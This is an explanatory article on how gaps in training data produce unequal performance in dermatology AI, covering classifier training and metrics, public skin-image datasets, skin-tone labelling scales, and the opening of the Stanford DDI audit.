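# How gaps in training data become unequal performance in dermatology AI

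## How skin-image classifiers learn and how their failures are measured

Dermatology AI is software that takes a picture or other measurement of the skin and returns a diagnosis, a ranked list of diagnoses or an estimate of risk. Most of it is for finding skin cancer. Some programs work on clinical photographs, which are taken with an ordinary camera or phone. Others need dermoscopic images, the magnified and specially lit pictures that a clinician takes through a handheld instrument called a dermatoscope. Developers train both kinds of program on collections of past images labelled with a diagnosis. Few of these collections contain many pictures of dark skin, and some diseases and parts of the body hardly appear. A coverage gap is a kind of patient, disease, body site or image that is rare or absent in the training data. Programs often make more errors on patients who fall into a gap, and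 the tests developers run before release often don't reveal this.

### Skin cancer in light and dark skin

Most skin cancers are basal cell or squamous cell carcinomas, and doctors cure almost all of them. Melanoma, a cancer of the pigment-making cells, accounts for about 1% of cases but most of the deaths. The American Cancer Society (2026), in *2026 cancer facts and figures*, expects 112,000 invasive melanomas and 8,510 melanoma deaths in the United States in 2026. *Statistics at a Glance*, from the US National Cancer Institute's SEER registry programme, puts five-year survival at 100% for melanoma that has not left its original site, 76% once it has reached nearby lymph nodes and 34% after distant spread, not counting deaths from other causes. The dangerous mistake for a diagnostic tool is therefore to clear a melanoma that a surgeon could still have removed in time.

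Melanoma is far rarer in people with dark skin. US cancer statistics record race rather than skin tone, so race is used here as a rough stand-in. *Trends in Melanoma Incidence, Prevalence, Stage at Diagnosis, and Survival* (Okobi, Abreo and colleagues, 2024) reports 30.2 new cases per 100,000 White people in 2021 and 0.9 per 100,000 Black people. Of the 928,191 people living with a melanoma diagnosis from a 20-year period, 3,222 were Black, or about one in 290. Yet five-year survival was 93.2% for White patients and 67.6% for Black patients. Late diagnosis explains much of the difference. According to the review *From Excision to Immunity*, 55% of Black patients have localised disease at diagnosis, compared with 86% of White patients, and 20% already have distant spread, compared with 4%. Late diagnosis probably does not explain everything, since *Precision Oncology in Melanoma* reports lower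 survival for Black patients even within stage I and within stage III.

Melanomas also tend to appear in different places on dark and light skin. Acral melanoma grows on the palms, on the soles or under the nails, and it is rare in everyone. *Acral lentiginous melanoma incidence by sex, race, ethnicity, and stage* (2023), which draws on registries covering 99% of the US population, reports 2.3 cases per million non-Hispanic White people and 1.8 per million non-Hispanic Black people. But other melanomas are so uncommon in dark skin that the acral type makes up a much larger share of melanomas there. *Clinical Characteristics and Special Considerations in the Management of Rare Melanoma Subtypes* puts that share at 33–36% in Black patients in the United States, 1% in non-Hispanic White patients and as much as 80% in African patients.

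These shares are less certain than they appear, partly because many registry records don't state the type of melanoma. Culp and Lunsford (2019), in *Melanoma Among Non-Hispanic Black Americans*, found that 16.7% of melanomas in that group were acral, but another 63.8% had no specified type. Excluding the unspecified cases raises the acral share to 46%. On any of the US figures, at least half of the melanomas in Black patients may occur outside the palms, soles and nails, so a tool for these patients must handle more than acral skin.

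Acral melanoma is easy to mistake for something harmless. *A comprehensive review and case series of adjuvant and neoadjuvant therapies* lists warts, calluses and fungal infections among the conditions it resembles, and cites an estimate that about half of cases have reached stage III or IV by diagnosis. Under the dermatoscope, the pigment tends to form parallel lines along the ridges of the skin, a different sign from those of melanoma on the back or leg.

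### From an image to a score

A digital image is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel. A classifier is a formula that turns this grid into a score between 0 and 1 for each diagnosis. The formula is now almost always a neural network, which has millions of adjustable numbers called weights. In a convolutional network, for years the standard design in this field, the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into larger patterns such as an irregular border. Before the image is classified, software commonly removes hairs, evens out the colours and outlines the lesion (Sonune, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*). Some systems also use the patient's age and sex and the position of the lesion.

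Training sets the weights. The network produces a score for a labelled image, the training program computes a penalty for the distance between score and label, and it then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the score for the correct answer. A melanoma with a melanoma score of 0.9 costs 0.11, and one with a score of 0.1 costs 2.30. What training minimises is the average penalty over all N images:

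L = (1/N) × Σ −ln(score of the correct diagnosis for image i)

Every image counts equally in this sum unless the developer adds weights. If 2% of the images show dark skin, they supply 2% of its terms. Labelled medical images are scarce, so developers often start with a network trained on everyday photographs and train it further on skin images, which is called fine-tuning.

To turn a score into a decision, developers set a decision threshold, the score above which the output counts as positive. They choose it using development data, typically images they didn't use to train the weights. They might, for example, choose the highest threshold that still flags 95% of the cancers in those images. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also leads to more biopsies of harmless moles.

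The finished classifier is then tested on images that were not used in either step. The images have to be split by patient. If pictures of the same mole end up on both sides of the split, the network can score well simply because it was trained on that mole, and Sonune and colleagues warn that such leakage may inflate published results. Even with a clean split, the test images come from the same clinics, cameras and patient populations as the training images, so they have the same coverage gaps. External validation, which uses data from a source not used to build the model, is a harder test, although the second collection can easily lack the same kinds of patients as the first.

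### The basic measures

Suppose that a test set contains 1,000 lesions and that biopsies have shown 100 of them to be cancers. At its chosen threshold, a classifier gives these results:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 180 | 720 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless lesions that it clears. A classifier that flags 90 of 100 cancers and clears 720 of 900 harmless lesions has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Its accuracy is 810 of 1,000, or 81%. Accuracy can mislead because a program that cleared every lesion would score 90% while missing every cancer. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the accuracy for each class. It is 85% for the classifier and 50% for the program that clears everything.

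Accuracy alone can hide missed cancers. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Dowie, 2025) reviews a test of a commercial triage program on 163 images from patients with Fitzpatrick skin types IV to VI. The Fitzpatrick scale runs from I, the lightest, to VI, the darkest. Dermatologists made it to record how skin reacts to sun, and researchers now widely use it to label skin tone. The program's accuracy was 86.5%, one of the better results on dark skin. But only 11% of the images, about 18, showed a malignant tumour. An accuracy of 86.5% allows for 22 errors, so the program could have missed every cancer and still had the same accuracy.

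Sensitivity, specificity and both kinds of accuracy change with the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random cancer above a random harmless lesion, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its independence from the threshold makes it convenient for comparing models, but a clinic works with one threshold, and AUC does not show whether that threshold is a good one. A high AUC also does not guarantee calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a calibrated model, three in ten lesions with a score of 0.3 are cancers. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) notes that even a model that separates the classes perfectly may be poorly calibrated.

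Each of these figures comes from a limited number of patients, so it needs a confidence interval. If a study were repeated many times and a 95% interval calculated each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. If a classifier finds 90 of 100 cancers, the interval runs from 83% to 94% by Wilson's method, a common choice for proportions. If it finds 9 of 10, the rate is also 90%, but the interval runs from 60% to 98%.

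Studies of dark skin often have sample sizes closer to ten than to 100. Dowie cites a test of the general chatbot ChatGPT-4o in which sensitivity for melanoma was 100% (confidence interval 57–100%) on skin types I–II, 29% (8–64%) on types III–IV and 43% (16–75%) on types V–VI. Samples of five, seven and seven melanomas would produce these intervals. The fall from the lightest group to the other two may well be real, but at those sample sizes the difference between 29% and 43% is one melanoma.

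A total over all patients has narrower intervals, and it can hide a failure completely. Take 1,000 cancers, 950 of them in a group where the classifier has 90% sensitivity and 50 in a group where it has 50%. It flags 855 in the larger group and 25 in the smaller one:

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50% = 88%

An overall sensitivity of 88% would look respectable, even though the classifier misses half the cancers in the smaller group. For melanoma, that group's share of patients could be well below 5%. Black patients make up about 0.35% of the people in Okobi and colleagues' count, and with that share the overall sensitivity would be 89.9%. The remedy is subgroup evaluation, which reports performance separately for each group of patients, but small groups often have too few cases for a precise estimate. With a 5% share, a test with 200 cancers would include ten from the smaller group, and detecting five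 of those ten would give a confidence interval for sensitivity of 24% to 76%.

### The kinds of coverage gap

Skin tone is the gap researchers discuss most. Dowie cites a systematic review of 232 studies of skin cancer AI, in which only 1.3% of the studies described patients' Fitzpatrick skin type and 3.2% of the images showed types IV to VI. Because so few studies record skin tone, most published results cannot be compared across skin tones. The scales used to record it also have problems.

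A disease gap can look like a skin-tone gap. In another study in Dowie's review, researchers in Uganda tested a program called Skin Image Search on patients with type VI skin. It was right in 17% of cases, compared with 69.9% in its training results on lighter skin. Its accuracy in Uganda ranged from 80% for dermatitis to 0% for fungal infections. Skin colour alone cannot explain that range, since all of these patients had dark skin. The 69.9% also came from different images with their own mix of diseases. Both gaps probably contributed to the difference between the two totals, but the totals cannot separate their effects.

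Training data can also underrepresent lesions on some parts of the body. Shah, Arya and colleagues (2020), in *4320 Acral, Head and Neck Melanoma Subtype Classification Performance*, trained a network on 10,008 public dermoscopic images, of which ten showed an acral melanoma. Adding more images does not by itself fix this. *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology Image Analysis* describes how Julia Winkler and her team tested Moleanalyzer pro, a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images, on six sets of melanomas and harmless lesions. The network performed well on most of the sets but not on melanomas under the nails or on mucous membranes.

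The type of image matters because a dermatoscope shows structures that a phone camera cannot. Sonune and colleagues caution that a system with good results on dermoscopic collections may perform differently on smartphone pictures. As for age, SEER data show that only 0.3% of new US melanomas occur in people under 20 and nearly 28% in people aged 65 to 74, so even a collection that mirrored the population would contain almost no melanomas in children. These gaps also overlap, so a phone picture of a dark spot on the sole of a Black teenager falls into four of them.

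### How a gap becomes an error

Gaps in training data lead most directly to unequal performance when the network never learns the features it needs. In Shah and colleagues' training set, the ten acral melanomas supplied a thousandth of the average penalty, so learning the parallel lines of pigment that mark them would barely have lowered it. The network still returns a score for an image of a sole, but it computes that score from patterns it learned on other skin. Skin colour can have a similar effect. Dowie reports that lesions stand out less from the surrounding skin in types V and VI, and that programs have more trouble outlining them.

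Some of the difference in performance between groups may remain even if more images are collected and every group is equally represented. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) uses the term presentation disparity for cases where the same disease looks different in different groups, and notes that the disease is not necessarily equally predictable in all of them. There is little evidence on this for skin. Dowie mentions an experiment with equally large sets of images of light and dark skin, in which the model recognised 60% of melanomas on light skin and 53% on dark skin. Each set had only 150 images, so the seven-point difference could easily be due to chance.

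An error can also arise when the network has learned the right features but a threshold that works on one skin tone fails on another. For example, four cancers on light skin might score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, while every harmless lesion scores below 0.4. A threshold of 0.45 separates them perfectly. If weaker contrast lowers every score by 0.2 on dark skin, four similar cancers there would score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the same threshold would miss two of them. Comparing AUC by skin tone would not reveal this problem, because every cancer still ranks above every harmless lesion within each group, so both AUCs are 1.

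Labels are another weak point. The best ones are confirmed by biopsy, which means examining tissue under a microscope, but many images are labeled with a dermatologist's diagnosis from the picture. Dowie notes that there is often no follow-up to correct these labels. If doctors miss more cancers on dark skin, the collection will contain cancers on dark skin labeled "benign", and the network will learn to repeat the mistake.

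Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested how labelling some of one group's diseased patients as healthy affects a classifier's accuracy for that group. For each of eleven pairings of a medical image dataset with a patient characteristic, they relabelled a random 25% of one group's diseased members as healthy. They trained ten models on these labels and ten on the original ones, then tested all of them on correct labels. The effect on accuracy depended on how easily a network could tell the groups apart from the image alone. On chest X-rays, where this was easy (an AUC above 0.9), accuracy tended to fall for the mislabelled group. On skin images, they found no significant loss, whether they split the patients by age, sex or skin type.

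Their explanation is that a network that cannot tell the groups apart has to apply one rule to everybody, so the mislabelled group benefits from the other group's correct labels. This is only mildly reassuring for dermatology, because the AUC for telling skin types I–III from IV–VI was 0.891, just under the level at which the losses began. Real doctors also do not mislabel at random, and presumably miss the cancers that are hardest to recognise.

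Labels in the test set can also be wrong. If a model correctly flags a cancer that a doctor recorded as benign, the evaluation counts it as a false alarm. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) concludes that a fair model should then appear unequal, because it disagrees most often with the labels of the group whose disease the doctors missed. A model that missed the same cases as the doctors would look better in this evaluation.

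The remaining route is through disease frequencies. In the table above, one lesion in ten was a cancer, and 90 of the 270 flagged lesions, a third, were cancers. If the same classifier is used in a general practice where one lesion in 100 is a cancer, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it flags nine cancers and 198 harmless lesions out of every 1,000 lesions, so about 4% of the flagged lesions are cancers. The same score also corresponds to a lower probability of cancer. If a score of 0.5 did correspond to even odds of cancer in the original setting, the image evidence must have multiplied the starting odds of 1 to 9 by nine. In the general practice, the starting odds are 1 to 99, so the same evidence raises them to 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%.

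In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) measured how changes in class frequency affected classifiers on 30 medical image tasks, none of them from dermatology. They compared a balanced test set with simulated clinics in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration got worse as the imbalance grew, thresholds tuned on the development data were no longer the best ones, and the accuracy of networks that had not been readjusted changed by as much as 18 percentage points. AUC and balanced accuracy do not depend on disease frequency, so they are suitable for comparing collections but cannot reveal these problems. If developers can estimate the new frequencies, they can correct for the change fairly easily by readjusting the scores. Only one of 53 earlier papers that had used the same data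 mentioned any readjustment.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A difference between the data that a developer built a model on and the data that it meets in use is a distribution shift. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, sort such differences by what has changed:

- In a demographic shift the patients are different, for example older.
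- In a covariate shift the images are different even for the same disease in the same kind of patient, for example because another clinic uses another camera. (Other authors often use this term more narrowly, for cases where nothing except the images changes.)
- In a label shift the diagnoses are different for the same kind of patient, either because a disease is more or less common or because doctors there assign labels in another way.
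- In a compound shift more than one of these happens together.

A demographic shift can lower the overall figures without any change in how well the model performs on each group. If the group with 50% sensitivity in the earlier example supplied half of the cancers instead of 5%, total sensitivity would drop from 88% to 70%. The model was already missing half of that group's cancers, but the group supplied too few cases to lower the average much.

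Compound shifts are harder to handle than single ones, and they are quite ordinary. Schrouff and colleagues describe a new imaging device that produces different pictures and also reaches different patients, who may be healthier or sicker than the earlier ones. They found all three components at once when they took a skin-condition model from the United States to Colombia. The correction that Godau and colleagues recommend for changed disease frequencies would not be enough there, because it depends on a given disease still producing the same kind of image.

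## What public skin-image collections contain and how they record skin tone

Most published skin classifiers were trained on a few public image collections. Doctors and website owners took nearly all of these images for other purposes, such as tracking a patient's moles or teaching students, and researchers gathered them later. The mix of patients and diseases in a collection therefore depends heavily on which clinics or websites supplied the images.

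### HAM10000 and the ISIC archive

HAM10000, short for "Human Against Machine with 10000 training images", is the best-known dermoscopic collection. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler assembled its 10,015 images from 20 years of records at the Medical University of Vienna and Rosendahl's skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia (*The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, 2018). The Vienna clinic specialises in people at high risk of melanoma, who often have many moles. The Queensland patients typically had severe sun damage. The images fall into seven classes: melanoma, ordinary moles, basal cell carcinoma, early forms of squamous cell carcinoma and three groups of harmless growths and blood-vessel lesions.

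Pathologists confirmed more than half of the diagnoses. For the rest, Tschandl and colleagues accepted a mole as harmless if it had not changed over three follow-up visits or a year and a half, or called a typical lesion benign if two of them independently agreed. A few facial lesions were diagnosed with a microscope that works on living skin. These alternatives apply only to harmless lesions, so every cancer label is based on a pathologist's examination of tissue.

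Tschandl and colleagues deliberately excluded lesions without pigment and lesions in the eye, under the nails or on mucous membranes. The training data for a network trained only on HAM10000 therefore includes no melanoma under a nail. HAM10000 also has no skin type labels. Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, describe it as strongly skewed towards light skin, as one would expect from the two clinics, but without labels the share of dark skin can only be estimated.

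HAM10000 is part of the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which combines images from many hospitals and supplies the data for a series of competitions. In February 2018 the archive held 13,786 dermoscopic images, 94% of which showed moles or melanomas. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) lists about 472,000 ISIC images, not counting HAM10000. The 2019 competition images came mainly from Barcelona and the 2020 images mainly from Australia. But 401,059 of the images, or 85%, come from a single 2024 release of small crops from whole-body photographs, mostly from US institutions. Almost all whole-body photographs in public collections show light-skinned adults.

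Common skin diseases are nearly absent from both HAM10000 and the wider archive. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) name eczema, fungal infections, impetigo and scabies as common conditions that cancer-centred training data largely lack.

### Fitzpatrick17k

Fitzpatrick17k consists of clinical photographs and covers many more diseases, with between 53 and 653 images of each of 114 conditions. Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, took its 16,577 images from two online atlases, DermaAmin and Atlas Dermatologico. Almost three quarters of the images show inflammatory and other diseases that are not growths, and 2,263 show cancers, including 573 melanomas. Groh and colleagues left out 22 categories because they were too broad, poorly photographed or very rare. These included the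 general categories for fungal, bacterial and viral infections, so Fitzpatrick17k does little to fill the gap for fungal disease.

The diagnoses came with the pictures, and whether biopsies support them is unknown. A dermatologist checked a random sample of 504 images and found that 69% clearly showed the labelled disease and 3.4% had the wrong label. A second dermatologist confirmed this error rate, which implies about 560 wrong labels in the whole collection. These errors have spread beyond skin classifiers. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) lists later projects that used the images to train or test image generators and models that answer questions about pictures.

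Groh and colleagues' main contribution was to add a Fitzpatrick type to almost every image. Types I and II have 7,755 images, types III and IV have 6,089, and types V and VI have 2,168, so the two lightest types have 3.6 times as many images as the two darkest. Types V and VI make up 13% of the whole collection but only 9% of the cancer images, or about 208. The collection has no images of type VI skin for 25 of the 114 conditions.

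Even these counts are too high, because Fitzpatrick17k contains many near-duplicates. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) used a list from an independent audit to remove them, which left 11,394 images. In a subset of 3,230 images that dermatologists had annotated in more detail, removing duplicates cut the images of types I and II by 23%, from 1,524 to 1,176, and those of types V and VI by 43%, from 424 to 242. The ratio of light-skin to dark-skin images rose from 3.6 to 4.9.

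### Training on some skin types and testing on others

Groh and colleagues then tested whether the skin types in the training images affect accuracy. They fine-tuned the last layers of VGG-16, a convolutional network, to choose among the 114 conditions. They trained one version on types I and II, one on III and IV and one on V and VI, and tested each version on the four types missing from its training data:

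| Trained on | Training images | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 7,755 | – | – | 15.9% | 14.2% | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| III–IV | 6,089 | 10.0% | 13.0% | – | – | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| V–VI | 2,168 | 4.4% | 5.5% | 9.1% | 12.9% | – | – |

Random guessing would be right 0.9% of the time. Within each row, accuracy is highest on the skin types next to the training types and lower on those further away. For example, the version trained on light skin was right on 15.9% of type III images and 9.0% of type VI images. Comparing rows is less informative because the dark-skin version was trained on little more than a quarter as many images as the light-skin version.

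The pattern supports the idea that a network does better on skin like the skin it was trained on, but other things could contribute. Each skin type has its own mix of diseases, and some diseases are easier to recognise than others. Duplicate images could also produce part of the effect. If annotators labelled one copy of a picture type II and the other copy type III, the version trained on types I and II had a test image in its training set. Annotators presumably confuse neighbouring types most often, so this leak would raise accuracy most on the types nearest to those used in training.

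Groh and colleagues also trained a version on a random selection of roughly three quarters of the images, including all skin types. Its accuracy was 15.8% on type I, 28.9% on type V and 15.5% on type VI, with no steady trend across skin types. Accuracy was highest on type V, even though there were fewer images of type V than of any of types I to IV. The number of images from a group is therefore a poor guide to a model's performance on that group, at least when the diseases also differ between groups.

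### Newer collections from volunteers and clinics

The Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN) collected photographs of skin problems from volunteers in the United States, recruited through advertisements in Google Search. About a third of the contributors reported a race or ethnicity other than White. Dermatologists labelled the conditions from the submissions and estimated skin type. After cleaning the data, Kunwor and colleagues had 6,517 images from 3,061 people. Most of the images showed conditions other than growths. They call the collection diverse in skin tone but not balanced.

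*DermaCon-IN* (2025) presents its collection as the first densely annotated one centred on Indian skin. It reports 5,450 clinical photographs of 2,993 patients from outpatient clinics in South India, annotated by board-certified dermatologists. Infections account for 2,227 of the images, inflammatory diseases for 1,592 and pigment disorders for 831. Cancer makes up at most a small part of the collection, so its contents are nearly the reverse of HAM10000's. The skin tone labels use both the Fitzpatrick scale and the newer Monk scale.

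PASSION contains 4,145 photographs of children in Madagascar, Guinea, Malawi and Tanzania, mainly showing eczema, fungal infections, scabies and impetigo. Neither PASSION nor DermaCon-IN is much use for detecting melanoma in dark skin. Stanford's DDI collection is much smaller, with 656 images and biopsy-confirmed labels, but has been more useful for this purpose.

### How much dark skin there is in total

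For a long time, hardly any public collection recorded skin tone. In *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, Wen and colleagues (2022) reviewed 21 open collections with 106,950 images. About 2% of the images had a recorded Fitzpatrick skin type, and little more than 1% had a recorded ethnicity. Of eleven public collections that Groh and colleagues considered, only PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian set of 2,298 smartphone pictures, had skin type labels. In *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions*, Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2026) count ten images of type V skin in PAD-UFES-20 and one of type VI.

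In the largest count so far, Gröger and colleagues combined 29 public collections with 1,135,082 images and estimated that 5.8% show skin types V and VI and 3.0% show patients under 18. They estimated from clinic data, cohort studies and population statistics that these groups make up 43.8% and 31.2% of people who visit dermatologists worldwide. New releases kept adding diseases on light skin over the years, but the range of diseases shown on types V and VI stayed close to zero. The collections also had few pictures of nail disease.

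The 5.8% figure depends on a model's predictions, because only about 3% of the images came with a recorded skin type. Gröger and colleagues trained the model on those images and used it to label the rest. Its macro-F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every skin type equal weight, was 0.57 on held-out images from the same collections but only 0.29 on PAD-UFES-20, where random guessing scored 0.20. Most errors were between neighbouring types. Gröger and colleagues point out that the predicted shares resemble the recorded ones, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because a model trained on mostly light skin will tend to reproduce that proportion. The true share could plausibly be a few points higher or lower, but not close to 43.8%.

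Some of the million images are also duplicates. Gröger and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing identification numbers, which doesn't catch copies with different numbers. Their total includes 16,574 images from Fitzpatrick17k, almost the full set, as well as SkinCAP, which they found to be practically a subset of Fitzpatrick17k. Several ISIC competition sets also overlap with the archives of the hospitals that supplied them. A developer who trains on one of these collections and tests on another may therefore be testing on some of the training images while reporting the result as external validation.

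### Four ways to record skin tone

Thomas Fitzpatrick's scale dates from 1975. *Beyond Fitzpatrick* (Ulrich, Zink and colleagues, 2025) reports that it began with four types for fairer skin and that the two darker types were added later. A dermatologist normally assigns a type after asking the patient about sunburn and tanning, but annotators who have only a photograph go by colour. A "type IV" in an image collection may therefore mean something different from a "type IV" in a patient's file.

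The Monk scale, by the sociologist Ellis Monk, describes only how skin looks. It has ten shades, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), and a rater chooses the closest one. It distinguishes dark skin tones more finely than the Fitzpatrick scale does. However, there is little public documentation of how Monk selected and spaced the shades.

A third method, the individual typology angle (ITA), replaces the rater with a formula. It uses two numbers from CIELAB, a colour system designed to match human vision. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* is the position between blue (negative) and yellow (positive):

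ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

Lighter skin has a larger individual typology angle (ITA). A patch of skin with L* = 64 and b* = 18 has an ITA of arctan((64 − 50)/18), or 37.9°. Researchers need cut-offs to convert this angle into a Fitzpatrick type, and the same angle can be assigned different types depending on the cut-offs they choose. Groh and colleagues tried a set adapted from earlier work, under which 37.9° is type III, and a set fitted to their own data, under which it is type II.

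Lighting can change the result much more. If a shadow lowers L* from 64 to 55 and b* stays at 18, the ITA falls to 15.5°, which is type V under the older cut-offs. Editing a photograph can also change the ITA. Tschandl and colleagues manually corrected some HAM10000 images that had a yellow or green tint, shifting the colours towards blue and red. If such a correction reduced b* from 18 to 12 while L* stayed at 64, the ITA would rise to 49.4°, and the same skin would count as type II.

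The fourth method is to measure the skin itself. A spectrophotometer records how much light the skin reflects at different wavelengths, and a colorimeter gives colour values such as L* and b*. Researchers can calculate ITA from these readings without depending on the lighting in a photograph. But the patient has to be present, so neither instrument can supply labels for images already in the archives. Converting ITA to skin categories also remains a weak point, because the original ITA classes came from more than 35,000 measurements of people of European ancestry only.

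### How well the methods agree

In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on 64 patients at a US cancer centre, with roughly equal numbers of each Fitzpatrick type. They measured agreement mostly with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's public *MSKCC Skin Tone Labeling Dataset* contains 4,879 dermoscopic images of these patients.

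Two raters who assigned Monk shades in person had a kappa of 0.75. When they used a commercial guide with 138 colour swatches, their kappa was only 0.45 for darkness and 0.37 for undertone, perhaps because so many swatches look alike. Repeated colorimeter readings were far more consistent. Their intraclass correlation, which measures agreement between continuous values much as kappa does between categories, was 0.98.

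The Monk scale was less reliable when raters used photographs. Ratings from whole-body photographs taken under white light agreed with the in-person ratings with a kappa of 0.61 and were on average 0.7 shades lighter. On the soles of the feet, where many melanomas in dark skin occur, the kappa was only 0.42.

Fitzpatrick labels assigned from pictures are often wrong by a step or more. Groh and colleagues compared their annotators with a dermatologist on 312 images. The annotators chose the same type as the dermatologist about 33% of the time and came within one step about 78% of the time, weighted by the number of images of each type. The final labels in Fitzpatrick17k combine annotations from two to five people per image, so they are probably somewhat more accurate. In Weir and colleagues' study, members of the public who labelled dermoscopic images through a phone app matched the type recorded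 in the clinic in 55.8% of cases. They matched it most often for type VI (79.6%) and least often for type IV (36.1%).

The choice of scale can also affect whether an evaluation detects a difference between patients. Weir and colleagues ran a melanoma classifier on harmless lesions and found that the distributions of its risk scores differed more between distant Monk shades than between distant Fitzpatrick types. An evaluation by Fitzpatrick type alone might therefore understate how unevenly a classifier performs on light and dark skin.

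Automatic labels from ITA appear accurate only under favourable conditions. Ulrich and colleagues calculated ITA from standardised whole-body scans of 214 patients in Munich and converted it into Monk shades, which matched the assigned shade in 89–92% of cases. Balanced accuracy was lower, at 66–68%, because most patients had intermediate skin tones. The method failed for Fitzpatrick types. On the patients' arms, it was correct for only one of the 214 patients (0.5%), and its balanced accuracy was 16.7%, the same as assigning every patient the same one of the six types.

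ITA performs worse on ordinary clinical and dermoscopic images. Alipour and colleagues cropped 920 patches of healthy skin from PAD-UFES-20 photographs and compared ITA with the dermatologists' Fitzpatrick labels. ITA matched the labels for 22.9% of the patches, while calling every patch type II would have matched 51.3%. Groh and colleagues' best version of ITA came within one step of the human label for 70% of Fitzpatrick17k images. In Weir and colleagues' dermoscopic images, ITA barely agreed with colorimeter readings from the same patients, with intraclass correlations between 0.00 and 0.19.

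Attia and Mukherjee found why some of these labels are wrong. They used ITA to sort 342 test images from HAM10000 by skin tone and inspected the "dark" group. Many of its images were dark because of shadows, hair, artefacts or the pigment of the lesion itself, rather than because the patient had dark skin, so they gave up on reporting accuracy by ITA group. The same error would affect reweighting training images by measured skin colour, since shadowed pictures of light skin would receive the extra weight meant for dark skin.

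### How wrong labels shrink a performance gap

Suppose that a test set contains 900 cancers on light skin and 100 on dark skin, and that a classifier flags 90% of the former and 70% of the latter. The true gap in sensitivity is 20 percentage points. Now suppose that the skin tone labels are wrong for 10% of the light-skin images and 20% of the dark-skin images. Grouping the cancers by label gives:

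| Label | Truly light | Truly dark | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 810 | 20 | 743 | 89.5% |
| Dark | 90 | 80 | 137 | 80.6% |

The measured gap is 8.9 points, less than half of the true one. More than half of the images in the "dark" group show light skin, and the classifier's good results on them hide its poor results on the rest. In general, if the labelling errors have nothing to do with how hard a cancer is to detect, then

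measured gap = true gap × (share of truly dark skin in the "dark" group − share of truly dark skin in the "light" group)

In the example, the measured gap is 20 × (0.471 − 0.024) = 8.9 points. Nearly all of the shrinkage comes from light images labelled as dark. If those 90 images were labelled correctly and only the 20 dark images were mislabelled, the measured gap would be 19.6 points. When dark skin is rare, even a small error rate among light images can leave the group labelled dark with more light images than dark ones, and this is the kind of error that Attia and Mukherjee found.

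Shadows and hair may also make a cancer harder to detect, and the labels can then create a gap unrelated to skin tone. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of cancers on both light and dark skin, except in the 90 shadowed images of light skin, where it flags 70%. With the same labels as before, its sensitivity would be 90% in the "light" group and 79.4% in the "dark" group. An evaluator would report a gap of almost 11 points between light and dark skin, even though the shadows caused all of it.

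## The Stanford audit of three skin cancer classifiers

Before 2022, no public benchmark contained biopsy-confirmed cancers on dark skin, so researchers had no shared way to measure how often a classifier missed them. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first one, the Diverse Dermatology Images set (DDI), assembled at Stanford, and tested three skin cancer classifiers on it. All three performed far below their original results and had a lower AUC on dark skin than on light skin. Much of the later debate about skin tone in dermatology AI refers to this audit. The detailed figures below are from the March 2022 preprint, because the abstract of the version published in *Science Advances* that August repeats the main conclusions without giving AUCs or sensitivities.

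### How the images were chosen

Daneshjou and colleagues searched Stanford's records from 2010 to 2020 for patients who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or Latino and who had undergone a skin biopsy. Staff at Stanford's clinics photograph every lesion they biopsy, usually with a clinic smartphone from about six inches away, so each pathology report comes with a clinical photograph. Two dermatologists determined each patient's Fitzpatrick type from the clinic visit notes, the photograph of the lesion and, if there was one, a portrait in the record. They disagreed with the clinic note in less than 1% of cases. These labels are probably much more reliable than labels annotators assign from a single picture.

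For each lesion on type V or VI skin, the team then looked for one on type I or II skin with the same diagnosis under the microscope. The two patients had to be of the same sex, at most ten years apart in age, and diagnosed within the same three-year period. The team limited the dates because phone cameras improved over the decade. If no such lesion existed, the team accepted one from a similar category, such as another kind of non-melanoma skin cancer, to keep the ratio of cancers to harmless lesions the same in both groups. Patients with type III or IV skin found during the search formed a third, unmatched group.

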